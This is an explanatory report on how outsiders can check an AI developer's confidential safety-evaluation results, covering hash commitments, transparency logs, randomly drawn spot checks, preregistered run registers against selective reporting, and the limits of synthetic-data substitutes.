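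A timestamp shows that the records existed by a certain date, but they may be much older. A developer could run a test in January, wait to see whether the result was convenient, and timestamp the records in June. To show that records are recent, the developer can include in them a value that nobody could have known earlier, such as that day's output from a public source of random numbers.

Anthropic's records of software vulnerabilities show why the date of a hash commitment can be uncertain. In April 2026, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, described flaws that the company's model had found in widely used programs. More than 99% had no fix yet, so they published hashes of some of the reports and promised to reveal the documents within 135 days of notifying the software's maintainers. By November 2, Anthropic's (2026) public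 ledger of such findings had 7,349 entries. Its "date committed" column comes from the company's own records, and Anthropic warns that this date can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the hash. A dated copy of the page, saved by someone else, would be better evidence of when an entry existed.

According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company never removes a hash from the ledger. If it edits the details of a finding, the new version gets a new hash and the old entry stays, marked as withdrawn. In November, Anthropic lowered three of its published totals after discovering that many of the reported findings were duplicates, and it marked the duplicates in the ledger. But Anthropic runs the ledger itself, so readers who don't keep copies of it must trust the company to follow this rule.

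### Transparency logs

A transparency log lets outsiders detect a broken rule themselves. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues) sets out a general standard, modelled on the public logs that record the certificates behind secure websites. The developer signs a statement, which can contain just the hash of a sensitive file instead of the file itself. The log's operator checks the signature, adds the statement to the end of the log and returns a signed receipt. The receipt contains the hashes that link the statement to the log's root, so anyone can check it without contacting the operator.

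Many of these logs are Merkle trees that keep growing. When the operator publishes a new root, it can supply a consistency proof, a short set of hashes showing that the old list is the unchanged beginning of the new one. It could not produce this proof if it had deleted an entry from the old list. It could still keep two lists and show one to the regulator and the other to the press, which the standard calls equivocation. The regulator and the press could detect this by comparing the signed roots they received.

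Bicakci recommends this kind of log for AI-assisted grant assessments, along with a trusted timestamp that predates any dispute. Even if the log contains only hashes, the order and timing of entries can reveal when a company built and signed something, and a burst of entries may give away a coming release. A log ensures that whoever signed a statement can't later deny it, but Birkholz and colleagues state that it doesn't stop anyone from registering a false one.

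### How many records to open

A reviewer can have a good chance of catching a dishonest developer without reading all 600 transcripts. Suppose the developer falsely labelled 12 compliant answers as refusals. The true total number of compliant answers would then be 24, or 4.0%, which is above the limit. The reviewer opens 60 different records at random.

The chance that the first record has a true grade is 588/600. If it does, 599 records remain, 587 of them with true grades, so the chance for the next one is 587/599. This continues up to the sixtieth record, for which the chance is 529/541. Multiplying all 60 fractions gives 0.28, the chance that the reviewer misses every false grade. The chance of finding at least one is therefore 72%.

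The general formula comes from counting samples. Let *C*(*a*, *b*) be the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. There are *C*(*n*, *m*) equally likely ways to choose *m* records from *n*. If *k* grades are false, *C*(*n* − *k*, *m*) of those samples contain none of them. So

*P*(at least one false grade) = 1 − *C*(*n* − *k*, *m*) / *C*(*n*, *m*)

For 600 records, this gives:

| Records opened | 1 false grade | 6 false grades | 12 false grades |
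|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10% | 47% | 72% |
| 150 | 25% | 82% | 97% |
| 300 | 50% | 98% | over 99.9% |

The middle column matters most for the developer's claim, because six hidden compliant answers would bring the total to 18, exactly 3%, and make "below 3%" untrue. A reviewer who wants a 95% chance of catching at least one of six false grades has to open about 235 records. A clean sample of 60 only rules out 28 or more false grades at 95% confidence, so the true number of compliant answers could still be as high as 39, or 6.5%.

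These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every false grade in the sample, which isn't always easy because graders often disagree about borderline answers. If the reviewer recognised only 70% of them, the 72% would fall to about 58%.

A small sample can deter cheating if the penalty is large enough. In *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026) consider someone who gains *G* from undetected cheating, loses *R* if caught, and cares only about the average outcome. Cheating has no expected gain if the chance of detection is at least *G*/(*G* + *R*). With a 10% chance of detection, the penalty has to be at least nine times the gain, while at 72%, a penalty of about 40% of the gain is enough.

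### Drawing the sample with public randomness

All of this depends on who chooses the records and when. A developer that drew its own sample could pick 60 correctly graded rows. If someone else drew the sample but the developer knew the rows before committing, it could correct those 60 and leave the false grades elsewhere. A reviewer could draw the sample after the commitment, but the public would then have to trust that the reviewer hadn't agreed on the rows with the developer beforehand. A developer that failed might also falsely accuse the reviewer of bias.

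A randomness beacon, a public service that publishes a new random number on a fixed schedule, solves both problems. The US standards agency NIST runs one and lists random selection for financial audits among the possible uses. In NIST's reference design, each output has 512 fresh random bits, a timestamp and a signature, and a chain of hashes connects it to earlier outputs. If a single organisation runs the beacon, users have to trust that it doesn't know the numbers in advance. In the drand network, several operators produce each number jointly, and nobody can predict it unless a set minimum of them collude. The version of drand that Karamuk and colleagues use produces a number every three seconds.

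Their protocol, NoCherry, works as follows:

1. The developer salts and hashes every record, and signs the list of commitments together with the share of records to open and the number of the current beacon round.
2. It sends the signed list to several independent servers. Each server notes the time and accepts the list only if it arrives at least a second before the beacon is due to publish the round after next.
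3. The beacon publishes that round. A fixed calculation combines the random number with the hash of the signed list to give the positions of the records to open. With a share of 10%, it selects exactly 60 of the 600.
4. The servers issue signed receipts, and the developer opens the selected records. Anyone with the receipts can repeat the calculation and confirm that these are the right ones.

*OVIG* (2026), a scheme for checking AI training runs, chooses its sample in a similar way. It hashes the committed Merkle root with a random value that becomes public only after the commitment.

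The developer could try to cheat by drawing repeatedly. If it changes the salts, the same 600 records produce a different list and therefore a different sample. It could register five lists and show the reviewer only the one whose sample contains the fewest false grades. A single sample of 60 has a 28% chance of missing all 12 false grades, but the chance that at least one of five samples misses them all is about 80%. Karamuk and colleagues prevent this by having the two sides agree on a name for the audit beforehand. Each honest server accepts only one list under that name, and the reviewer requires a receipt from every server in an agreed set. The protection holds as long as at least one of those servers is honest. It fails if there is no agreed name or if the developer can keep appearing under new identities.

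The developer also sees the sample as soon as the beacon publishes it. If the sample looks bad, the developer could claim that a server had failed and ask to start again. The reviewer should therefore ask the servers directly what they registered. If any of them holds a list under the agreed name, that list counts as the audit, and the developer fails unless it supplies all the receipts and openings. The drawback is that a real server fault can also make the developer fail. Karamuk and colleagues tested the timing on a local setup with three servers and haven't yet reported results from real use.

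For a one-off evaluation, a slower version would be enough. The developer registers its root in a public log on Monday and announces that the sample will come from a named beacon round on Wednesday at noon. Two days is plenty of time to confirm that the log contains the root.

### Who may read hazardous records

Opening a record means showing it to a reviewer, who doesn't have to publish it. A random sample of 60 will include, on average, 1.2 of the 12 answers the developer admitted were compliant, plus any hidden compliant answers that happen to be drawn. Most of the other opened transcripts will be refusals, though their prompts may also be sensitive.

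Before the draw, the two sides should agree on who may read the selected records. Otherwise the developer could hide false records by declaring them too dangerous to open. Karamuk and colleagues advise counting every selected record that the developer doesn't open as a failure. This rule is fair only if someone has clearance to read all 600 records, for example a government institute with the right specialists. The public can then receive the positions of the 60 selected records, the beacon round and the reviewer's signed finding on each record. Anyone can check that the positions are correct, but they have to trust the reviewer about the content.

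Anthropic's vulnerability ledger also shows some readers more than others. The public sees only a hash and a date until Anthropic reports the flaw to the software project. Anthropic then adds the severity ratings, and when the disclosure period ends, it adds the project's name and the type of flaw. Outsiders with restricted access see the details earlier. Six security firms engaged by Anthropic had reviewed 6,376 findings by November 2 and confirmed 6,009 as real. In its risk report on Mythos Preview, by contrast, Anthropic removed passages that might help someone misuse the model and showed them to an internal stress-testing team. A review by employees can catch mistakes, but it gives outsiders less reason to trust the result than an outside review would.

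Each new audit exposes more of the test. If a reviewer drew a new random 10% of the same 600 records for each of five audits, the developer would disclose about 246 different records in total. This limits how many times reviewers can spot-check a secret test set before the developer needs to replace the prompts.

### A matching hash and a true record

A matching hash shows that the data has not changed since the commitment, but not that the data was true. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the files behind their hashes "could be empty". Once they reveal the documents, anyone can test their claims by trying a reported flaw on the affected software. Revealing a transcript proves less, because the developer could have invented the answer before committing to it.

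Commitments don't show that the data is complete either. Suppose the developer had sent 640 requests and dropped 40 embarrassing ones before it built the tree. Every record in the tree would be genuine, and no sample drawn from it could reveal the missing 40. Karamuk and colleagues say that evidence about missing records has to come from outside their protocol. The same problem arises when a developer completes several runs and commits only to the best one.

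A hash also doesn't prove how someone produced a record. *Caleta* (Fisa, 2026) describes a program that starts a model only if the size and SHA-256 hash of its file match a manifest. The program labels a match "integrity_only" because the manifest could list the wrong model, and someone could replace the file after the check but before the model loads. The program also records each run, but the record is unsigned and comes from the program it describes, so Fisa says it doesn't prove to a third party that the run took place.

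A reader may learn little from hashes alone, as a report from July 2026 shows. *A Frozen 12B Beats Frontier Models on Verified Work* (Schelpe, 2026) describes a commercial system that pairs a small, unchanging model with a memory of solutions it has already checked. The headline result is 180 correct answers out of 180 on each of four models, with no new text generated. Schelpe withholds the architecture, algorithms and configuration. The report includes SHA-256 hashes of 41 result files, but Schelpe's company, Corbenic AI, offers the files themselves only to people who sign a non-disclosure agreement. There is also a free public demonstration.

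If one of the 41 files becomes public later, anyone who kept a dated copy of the list can check that it is the same file, byte for byte. In the demonstration, a visitor can send the same question twice and see whether the answers are identical. The demonstration also displays the number of tokens generated, but that figure comes from the company's own server.

Without signing the agreement, the reader can't add up the 180 results, see the questions or judge how the system checked its stored solutions. They also can't examine the hashed review of competing products, which Schelpe cites as evidence that none of them combines the same features. Someone who signs can compare the files with the hashes and recalculate the totals, but they would still have to take Schelpe's word that the files came from the runs described and that less favourable runs weren't left out. Depending on the terms of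 the agreement, they may also be unable to tell anyone what they found.

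## Selective reporting: registering runs before their results are known

Selective reporting, or cherry-picking, means publishing the favourable runs, models, prompts or figures and leaving out the rest. A developer does this if it runs a test several times and commits only to the best run. Outsiders don't know whether another run totalled 21, even if the hashes match, the 600 grades add up to 12 and a second grader agrees with those grades.

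Published reports rarely show whether developers have reported their results selectively. In *PREP-Eval*, a 2026 protocol for planning and reporting AI evaluations, Carro, Burnell and colleagues looked at recent system cards, the documents that developers publish about new models. The cards contained very little about why the developers had chosen the reported benchmarks or whether they had tested the model on others. Outsiders also seldom have a second party's score to compare. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered more than 100,000 published results and found that for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score.

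### Seven choices behind one number

The developer in the invented example makes at least seven choices that can lower its 2.0%:

- The checkpoint, which is a copy of the model saved at one point in its training. Developers usually have several candidates and could announce the score of the most cautious one.
- The prompt subset. If the 600 requests covered six topics with 100 requests each, and the true rate was 3% in every topic, there would be a 96% chance that at least one topic came out at 2% or lower.
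- The harness, including its limit on answer length.
- Elicitation, which is the effort spent drawing out what the model can do. A tester who tries fewer jailbreaks will usually get fewer compliant answers.
- The grader and its cutoff. The developer could try several graders and keep the most lenient.
- The stopping time. A developer that watches the count as it grows can stop during a good stretch, or abandon a bad run and blame a technical fault.
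- The threshold. A limit of 3% means little if the developer chose it after seeing 2%.

With only two options for each choice, the developer has 2⁷ = 128 possible results to pick from. It can also bias the reported result without meaning to deceive anyone. This happens when an engineer finds a fault in the harness after a bad result but never looks for one after a good result.

Elicitation is especially hard to judge from outside. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) examined how often various kinds of documents disclose how much effort went into elicitation, and found a rate of at most 21% in any group. System cards disclosed it less often than benchmark papers, though the comparison covers so few organisations that only its direction is reliable. The study's preregistered prediction was the opposite, and readers know it failed because the plan was on record.

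### The lowest of ten scores

Suppose the developer has ten comparable versions of its model, and each would comply with exactly 3.0% of all requests of this kind, so none is below the limit. The developer tests each version on 600 requests and announces only the lowest rate.

The standard deviation of one measured rate is

√(0.03 × 0.97 / 600) ≈ 0.0070, or 0.70 percentage points.

Among ten independent values from a normal distribution, the lowest is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean. The expected lowest rate is therefore

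3.0% − 1.54 × 0.70% ≈ 1.9%.

The normal distribution is only an approximation, because the number of compliant answers is a whole number and its distribution is slightly lopsided. To get an exact figure, let *X* be the number of compliant answers in one run. The lowest of ten counts is greater than *k* only if all ten are, which has probability *P*(*X* > *k*)¹⁰. Adding up these probabilities for *k* = 0, 1, 2 and so on gives an expected lowest count of 11.9, or 1.98%, almost exactly the developer's 12 of 600. A single such version has a 9% chance of scoring 12 or fewer, but the chance that at least one of ten does is 60%.

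The calculation assumes that the ten scores are independent. Independence is doubtful if all ten versions come from the same training run and face the same 600 requests, because an easy set of requests would improve all ten scores. If every pair of scores has a correlation of *ρ*, the expected gap between the lowest rate and 3.0% is multiplied by √(1 − *ρ*). At a correlation of 0.5, the expected lowest rate is about 2.2%, and at a correlation of 1 it is 3.0%.

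In practice the versions will also differ in how safe they really are, so picking the one with the lowest score tends to pick a safer version. This is a good reason to test several. But on average the score will still make the chosen version look safer than it is, because the score was low partly by luck. The developer can correct this by testing that version once more on new requests and announcing the result, whatever it is.

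### Twenty-seven private variants

The best-known dispute about this practice in AI concerns models' capabilities, not their safety. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, a user enters a prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the user votes for the better answer. The site then uses a statistical method called Bradley–Terry to estimate each model's strength from its wins and losses, accounting for the strength of its opponents.

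In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed about two million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 providers. They also collected random contests from the site between January and March 2025 to look for unreleased models under false names. They found 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and ten from Google. Meta's total rose to 43 when they included a separate leaderboard for models that handle images. Providers could test these variants, publish the best score and withdraw the rest.

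To measure the advantage, they submitted two identical copies of one model without telling the site. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. The paper also includes a simulation, but its figures conflict. A summary gives a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, while the main text gives about 50 points from 20. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

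LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the simulation's gains depend on a spread of scores the researchers picked arbitrarily, and put the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It also pointed out that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error. LMArena denied favouring anyone, saying that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any provider could submit as many variants as the site had room for. Singh and colleagues had seen no private variants from academic labs, and suspected that only some providers knew of the option.

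LMArena is right about the simulation, but the overlapping margins don't undermine the main argument, because the bias comes from picking the higher of two noisy scores. With margins of about 21 points, as in the test with identical copies, the better of two copies would gain roughly 6 points on average, and the best of 27 would gain roughly 22.

The operators' better argument is that users keep voting after a model's release, so the effect of early luck fades. They promised that if a provider had tested more than ten models in parallel, they would mark its score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. A safety figure has no such correction, so the 2.0% stays in the developer's report until someone repeats the test on new requests. For safety tests, the more useful proposal is Singh and colleagues' first one, to publish every score permanently and allow no withdrawals.

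### Registering the plan

Preregistration means depositing a study's plan in a time-stamped register before collecting any data. In the protocol by Carro and colleagues, the evaluator registers the goals, methods and planned analysis before running the test. The evaluator may depart from the plan, but must explain every departure to readers in a final report. The evaluator can also choose to show the plan only to a trusted third party, for example when it describes ways of attacking a model.

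In the 12-of-600 case, the plan should settle all seven choices, including what happens if the result is bad. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, requires a developer to state which results would have changed its conclusion. For full credit, the developer must also state whether it registered this interpretation beforehand, publicly or with a credible third party. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) would also have the plan state the types of harm and the lowest rate of harmful answers the test should be able to detect. Such a plan might have shown the developer in advance that 600 requests were too few to distinguish 2% from 3%.

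Software can lock in these criteria with little effort. With *PRML*, a 2026 tool from the Estonian company Falsify OÜ, the developer writes nine fields into a canonical file before the run, hashes the file and obtains an independent timestamp. Anyone can later check that the pass mark was set before the run. The tool can't yet connect the plan to the run that followed, and Falsify describes adoption as close to zero. Falsify also read 29 case studies from a Singaporean testing programme that asks participants to publish their pass thresholds, and could work out the decision rule in only three. The company is raising money for the tool, but it also reports an assurance firm's objection that the firm's assessment plans already fix the criteria before testing.

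Redaction can also stop a plan from matching its published hash. *ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark for long coding sessions, published the hashes of 15 planning documents, but six of the documents no longer matched after the author line was removed for anonymous review. A developer that expects to redact its plan should therefore also publish a hash of the redacted version.

A timestamp on a plan doesn't prove that the test came later. Carro and colleagues warn of covert "post-registration", in which someone registers a study they have already finished. Outside feedback makes this harder, because a reviewer may demand a change that nobody can make to a finished test. Researchers can also register a plan for a model that doesn't exist yet. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) takes this approach to p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until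 one gives a statistically significant result. The researchers tried 11 configurations on each of 14 existing models, then registered the final protocol on March 25, 2026, with a rule for which future models would count. They ran the confirmatory test on the first eligible release, Grok 4.20, and follow-up tests on five later models.

Registering the plan before a model's release works for outsiders, who can't test the model until then. A developer can test its own models much earlier, so it would have to register the plan before training produces the candidate versions.

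Few AI evaluations seem to have public plans. According to *PRML*, the preregistration field in the *Evaluation Cards* project was empty for all 635 benchmarks. Plans may still have existed, because Reuel and colleagues fill their cards from published material and leave pre-run commitments to separate registration systems. Some evaluators also keep their plans internal. Carro and colleagues note that UK AISI says it uses preregistration to speed up its work.

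### Registering each run

Even with a plan, the developer can carry it out ten times and choose which result to report. To guard against this, outsiders need a run register, a log in which the developer enters each run before sending the first prompt. The log numbers the runs consecutively, so a missing run leaves a gap. The opening entry for each run contains hashes of the plan, the model version and the prompts. The closing entry, due by a fixed date, contains the result or a cryptographic commitment to it. If the developer keeps the register in a transparency log, outsiders can detect later deletions.

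The invented developer's register might look like this:

| Run | Entered before the run | Entered after the run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Version A, 600 prompts | Finished, 19 complied |
| 2 | Version B, 600 prompts | Server failed after 240 prompts, 7 complied |
| 3 | Version B, 600 prompts | Finished, 17 complied |
| 4 | Version C, 600 prompts | Finished, 12 complied |

If the developer announced only run 4, the announcement would be true, but a reader of the register would know that the developer had tried three versions and could ask whether version C is the one on sale.

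Run 2 shows why the plan needs a rule for aborted runs. If the developer can discard a run whenever a server fails, it has a reason to look for a fault in every run that starts badly. The plan should list the acceptable reasons for stopping, none of which should depend on the answers, and require the developer to report any data collected before the stop. *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (2026) describes experiments on a Claude model that used a strict version of this rule. The software sent each request once, without automatic retries, and saved either the response or the error. A looser rule can also work if the changes are visible. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026) discloses 147 logged amendments to its plans and four faulty launches that the researchers halted and derived again. With that many amendments, a reader has to check whether each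 one came before or after the results it affected.

Someone also has to compare the register with the final report. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) includes an automatic audit that searches the text for each registered design released with the paper. When the researchers first ran it, it could account for only 10 of 44 designs. The final version accounts for all 47, including two that the researchers never carried out.

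Readers who know how many runs there were can adjust for them. A version must score nine or fewer for the whole confidence interval to fall below the limit. A single version with a true rate of 3.0% would do this only 1.4% of the time, but the lowest of ten independent versions with that rate would do it 13% of the time. For the best of ten to provide evidence at least as strong, it would have to score six or fewer. This is why *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) recommends that journal reviewers ask how many configurations the researchers tested.

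### What registration did for clinical trials

Drug companies also have reasons to hide bad results, so medicine has had public trial registers for decades. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, compared 55 large American trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with two of the 25 published from 2000 onwards. None of the earlier trials had been registered in advance, while all of the later ones had been registered before publication.

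Other things also changed around 2000, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate their effects from those of registration. Kaplan and Irvin found that researchers compared treatments with placebos about as often in both periods, so a shift to tougher comparisons doesn't explain the drop. Of the 25 registered trials, 12 found a significant benefit on a heart-related outcome other than the main one, so almost half could have been reported as successes if no main outcome had been declared.

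Researchers still depart from their registered plans. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks, and found undeclared discrepancies in 58 of 67. Researchers had added 365 outcomes without disclosing that they were new. All five journals had endorsed the reporting rules that these trials broke. Each trial took between one and seven hours to check. The team sent 58 correction letters to the journals, which published 23. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received.

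How complete a register is seems to depend on how strong the incentive to register is. *Registration of published randomized trials*, a review of earlier studies, estimated that the share of published trials with a registration rose from 25% in 2005 to only 52% in 2015. Registration was much more common among trials that companies needed for drug approval. According to *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval*, registration of these trials rose from 64% to 100% after a 2007 US law required it, and reporting of results in the register rose from 10% to 100%. Before the law, 10 of 29 trials without a positive result stayed unpublished, and researchers published another seven with a misleading interpretation. After the law, there were only six trials without a positive result, and researchers published all of them, one with a misleading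 interpretation.

Where no approval is at stake, compliance is weaker. The US drug regulator, the FDA, estimated in 2026 that 29.6% of trials very likely subject to the reporting duty had no results in the register. It sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. In October it sent formal noncompliance letters to two companies (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs*). But even a weakly enforced duty may help. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* found summary results in the register for 46% of 1,091 trials, and compared this with 77% in earlier research on trials under a federal mandate.

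### Finding the runs that nobody registered

A register can't reveal unregistered runs. The audit in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, for example, starts from the registered designs, so it would miss any experiment the researchers kept off the register.

Regulators and customers could refuse to consider any result without an earlier entry in the register. A developer would then have to register every run it might want to cite before knowing which ones would turn out well. In medicine this works partly because a trial takes years and involves hospitals, patients and ethics committees, who would notice a secret one. But a developer can send 600 prompts to its own model in an afternoon. It could test ten versions in private, pick the one that complied with 12 requests, and then register a "first" run of that version on the same prompts, which would probably give a similar count.

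Computing records might expose some rehearsals. Developers keep logs of which jobs ran on which chips, and an auditor could look for jobs that loaded a candidate version together with the test prompts. The total amount of computing would not reveal them, because the test is too small. At 1,000 tokens per answer, the whole test would generate 600,000 tokens, which is 0.0006% of one day's output for a service that generates 100 billion tokens a day. The auditor would need a log of individual jobs, but the developer writes that log and could alter it. The developer could also hide the test among ordinary customer requests or run it on rented machines.

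The records are more useful for counting versions. Training uses far more computing than a short test and leaves a series of large saved files, so an auditor can ask for an explanation of each candidate version missing from the register. The records would also help with long tests of AI agents, which use more machines and time. For short tests, a senior executive's signed statement that the register is complete may be more effective, if a false statement carries a legal penalty and employees can safely report one.

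The most reliable way to prevent a rehearsal is to keep the prompts from the developer. If a separate evaluator writes the 600 requests and reveals none of them before the developer submits a version, the developer can't practise on them. It can still test ten versions on its own requests and submit the one with the lowest score, but this no longer biases the published figure, because luck on those requests doesn't carry over to the evaluator's. A version with a true rate of 3.0% will average 3.0% on the evaluator's test, however many others the developer tried. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST has started a similar programme, which tests models on data they have not seen.

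The evaluator must use new prompts for each submission, since the developer's servers receive the old ones during the test. The developer may also learn what kind of request to expect and train the model specifically to refuse it. The evaluator could also report runs selectively, especially if the developer is paying for the work, so it should enter its own runs in a public register.

Controlling the prompts also achieves little if the developer controls what the evaluator may publish. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use non-public information. The contract should therefore require the evaluator to publish the count for every submitted version by a fixed date, including versions the developer withdraws after seeing the score.

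## Synthetic data and noisy statistics in place of the real records

A developer that can't release its records can give outsiders several kinds of substitute. People use the term "synthetic data" loosely for more than one of them.

Mock records have the format of the real ones but meaningless contents. In the invented case, a mock file would have 600 rows with the right column names, random grades, and filler text in place of the prompts and answers. Synthetic records also imitate the statistics of the real ones. The developer fits a model to the sealed table and draws new rows from the model, so the compliance rate, the mix of topics and the usual answer length stay roughly the same, although no row describes a real request.

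The developer can also release a different test. This might be a public sample of the real prompts or a milder proxy, such as questions about a harmless bacterium in place of a dangerous one. Finally, it can publish noisy statistics, which it calculates from the real records and then changes by a random amount.

| Substitute | Which of the five checks it allows |
|---|---|
| Mock records | None on the real result, but outsiders can look for faults in the scripts |
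| Synthetic records | None on the real result, but outsiders can also try out an analysis on plausible data |
| Public sample or milder proxy | Re-scoring and re-running, for the released prompts only, and some evidence on validity |
| Noisy statistics | Approximate recomputation, if outsiders trust the developer to have used the real records |

None of them allows an integrity check, because the hash of a substitute shows nothing about the sealed files.

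Outsiders can use synthetic data to test the developer's code, but not to verify the developer's reported result. Suppose the developer's counting script, count.py, treats blank grades as refusals. An outsider could find the error by blanking out a few grades in a mock or synthetic file and running the script. But if the script returns about 2% on the synthetic file, that shows only that the developer generated the rows from a statistical model with a 2% compliance rate. A developer that counted 21 compliant answers could falsely report 12 and fit the statistical model to that number.

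### How closely synthetic results follow real ones

Some of the best evidence on synthetic data comes from the US Census Bureau, which combined a household survey with tax and benefit records in a file too sensitive to release. The Bureau published a synthetic version, the SIPP Synthetic Beta. Statistical models generated every value in it, one variable at a time, drawing each value to fit the synthetic values already drawn for that person.

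Two of the bureau's economists, Stanley and Totty, ran the same analyses on both files in *A Penny Synthesized Is a Penny Earned?* (2024). The median difference was 8% for descriptive figures such as averages, and 24% for regressions, which estimate how variables are related. The regressions led to the same statistical conclusion 63% of the time. Most of the failures missed a relationship that was present in the real data. According to their later chapter, *Synthetic Data and Social Science Research*, this happened in 33% of the estimates, while about 2% showed a false relationship and another 2% reversed a real one.

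Results also varied a lot between projects. *Using containers for analysis validation at scale* (Vilhuber, 2024) compared confidence intervals from synthetic and real data for six requests from users of this file and of a synthetic business database. The average overlap ranged from 10% to 87%. Stanley and Totty expect newer methods to do better and regard their own figures as a lower bound.

The errors Stanley and Totty found would matter in a safety test. The synthetic data reproduced medians more accurately than means because the models blur extreme values, and a safety figure depends on rare cases, here 12 rows in 600. Relationships between variables also disappear if the model generating the data leaves them out. When they merged outside data into the synthetic file, the relationships between the outside data and the synthetic variables almost disappeared. If 11 of the 12 compliant answers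 concerned one kind of weapon, and the developer's model generated grades without regard to topic, the synthetic table would spread the compliant answers across all the topics and an outsider would not see the weakness.

### What synthetic records can leak

Synthetic data that matches the real data more closely is more useful to outsiders but riskier for the people or prompts in the real data. In the worst case, it reproduces some of the original records. It can also allow membership inference, in which an attacker who already has a record works out whether it was in the real data. Several synthetic records unusually similar to the attacker's record suggest that it was. If the 600 requests came from users' conversations, an attacker could learn that a particular person had asked about explosives.

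The U.S. Census Bureau tested its synthetic file before release, and its *Synthetic SIPP Data* page calls the probability of linking a record to an actual person negligible. Commercial products offer less assurance. *Position* (2026), a paper on vendors' privacy claims, found no outside audit of the synthetic data tools from Tonic.ai or Hazy. Hazy measures the risk by simulating membership attacks itself. Tonic.ai can add formal privacy protection but leaves it off by default. A developer that uses such a tool should therefore have someone else attack the synthetic file before publishing it.

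Even a file that passes this test may be unsafe to publish, because privacy methods protect individuals but don't remove dangerous information. A realistic synthetic answer about making a nerve agent could be as dangerous as the real one. Synthetic data is therefore better suited to the table of topics, lengths and grades than to the transcripts.

### Public samples and milder proxies

A public sample of prompts can predict results on a hidden set well if the two sets are similar. *NitiBench+* (2026), a benchmark of Thai legal questions, has a public validation set and a private test set. Across 13 models, the average score differed between the sets by 0.05 points, and the rankings were nearly identical, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99. This similarity also helps detect contamination, because a later model that does much better on the validation set than on the test set has probably seen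 the validation set.

*NitiBench+* cites GSM1k, a private rebuild of a public arithmetic benchmark, on which several model families scored up to 13% lower than on the original.

A sample also gives a less precise estimate than the whole test. If the developer released 60 of its 600 prompts and the model complied with one of them, the 95% confidence interval for the compliance rate would run from 0.3% to 8.9%, which is too wide to show whether the model meets a 3% limit.

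Milder proxies are harder to justify. A test about a harmless bacterium can show whether a model knows laboratory methods that also apply to a dangerous one, but it is a poor guide to refusals, because developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and answer harmless ones. A model could answer every question in the proxy and refuse all 600 real requests. Before relying on a proxy, an evaluator with access to both tests should run several models on each and publish how well the scores agree.

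### Flattering substitutes

The developer has a lot of freedom in building a substitute. It could choose 60 public prompts from the 588 that the model refused, or generate 20 synthetic files and release the one that makes the model look safest. Outsiders could replicate every result from the released file and still be misled about the sealed data.

A randomness beacon can choose the prompts for a public sample, as in a spot check. The developer should report how many of the chosen prompts it withheld as too hazardous.

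To check synthetic tables, *AuditLock* (2026) proposes that the data holder fix the candidate files, the analyses, the acceptable errors and the audit schedule before anyone accesses the protected data. The audit then gives one error bound that covers all the analyses together, so the holder can't report only the ones that matched. The audit must also include a negative control, a case that ought to fail, and show that it does. In the invented example, the planned analyses should include compliance by topic, and a synthetic file with its grades shuffled could serve as the negative control.

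### Sending the code to the data

Outsiders can get closer to the real result if the holder agrees to run their code. They write and test a script on synthetic data, and the holder runs it on the real data, screens the output for anything confidential and sends back the rest. Stanley and Totty call this validation. In what they call verification, the holder returns only a measure of how similar the synthetic and real results are. *Providing Access to Confidential Research Data Through Synthesis and Verification* (2017) warns that even these measures leak some information about the confidential data.

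In the invented case, an outsider might suspect that the developer had counted answers cut off by the length limit as refusals. The outsider would write a script that counts such answers and recalculates the refusal rate without them. The developer would run it on the sealed table and return the count and the new rate. This is recomputation, and the outsider can choose a calculation that the developer never planned to publish.

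The Census Bureau has offered this service for its synthetic data for more than a decade. Researchers wrote their code on a Cornell University server until it closed in 2022, by which time it had about 300 registered users. Vilhuber, who helped run the server, reports that the bureau at first returned results in less than ten weeks, while direct access to the confidential data took months to arrange. New disclosure rules later made the wait much longer. Researchers now download the synthetic files to their own machines, and the bureau says that validation can take as little as seven business days for simple results and clean code. It processes uploads only twice a month and limits how much output each project can have validated. It also strongly urges researchers not to publish results from the synthetic data alone.

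Much of the delay came from running other people's code. Scripts failed because of missing files or different software versions. Some researchers had typed intermediate results from the synthetic data into their scripts instead of having the scripts calculate them. In a safety evaluation, that mistake would put synthetic numbers into a result that is supposed to come from the real records.

Vilhuber proposes that researchers submit their work in a container, a single file that contains the code and all the software it needs. The data holder can then confirm that the container runs on the synthetic data before running it on the real data. Of more than 8,000 packages of code and data behind published economics articles, 30% had a master script that could run everything, and only 0.13% used containers.

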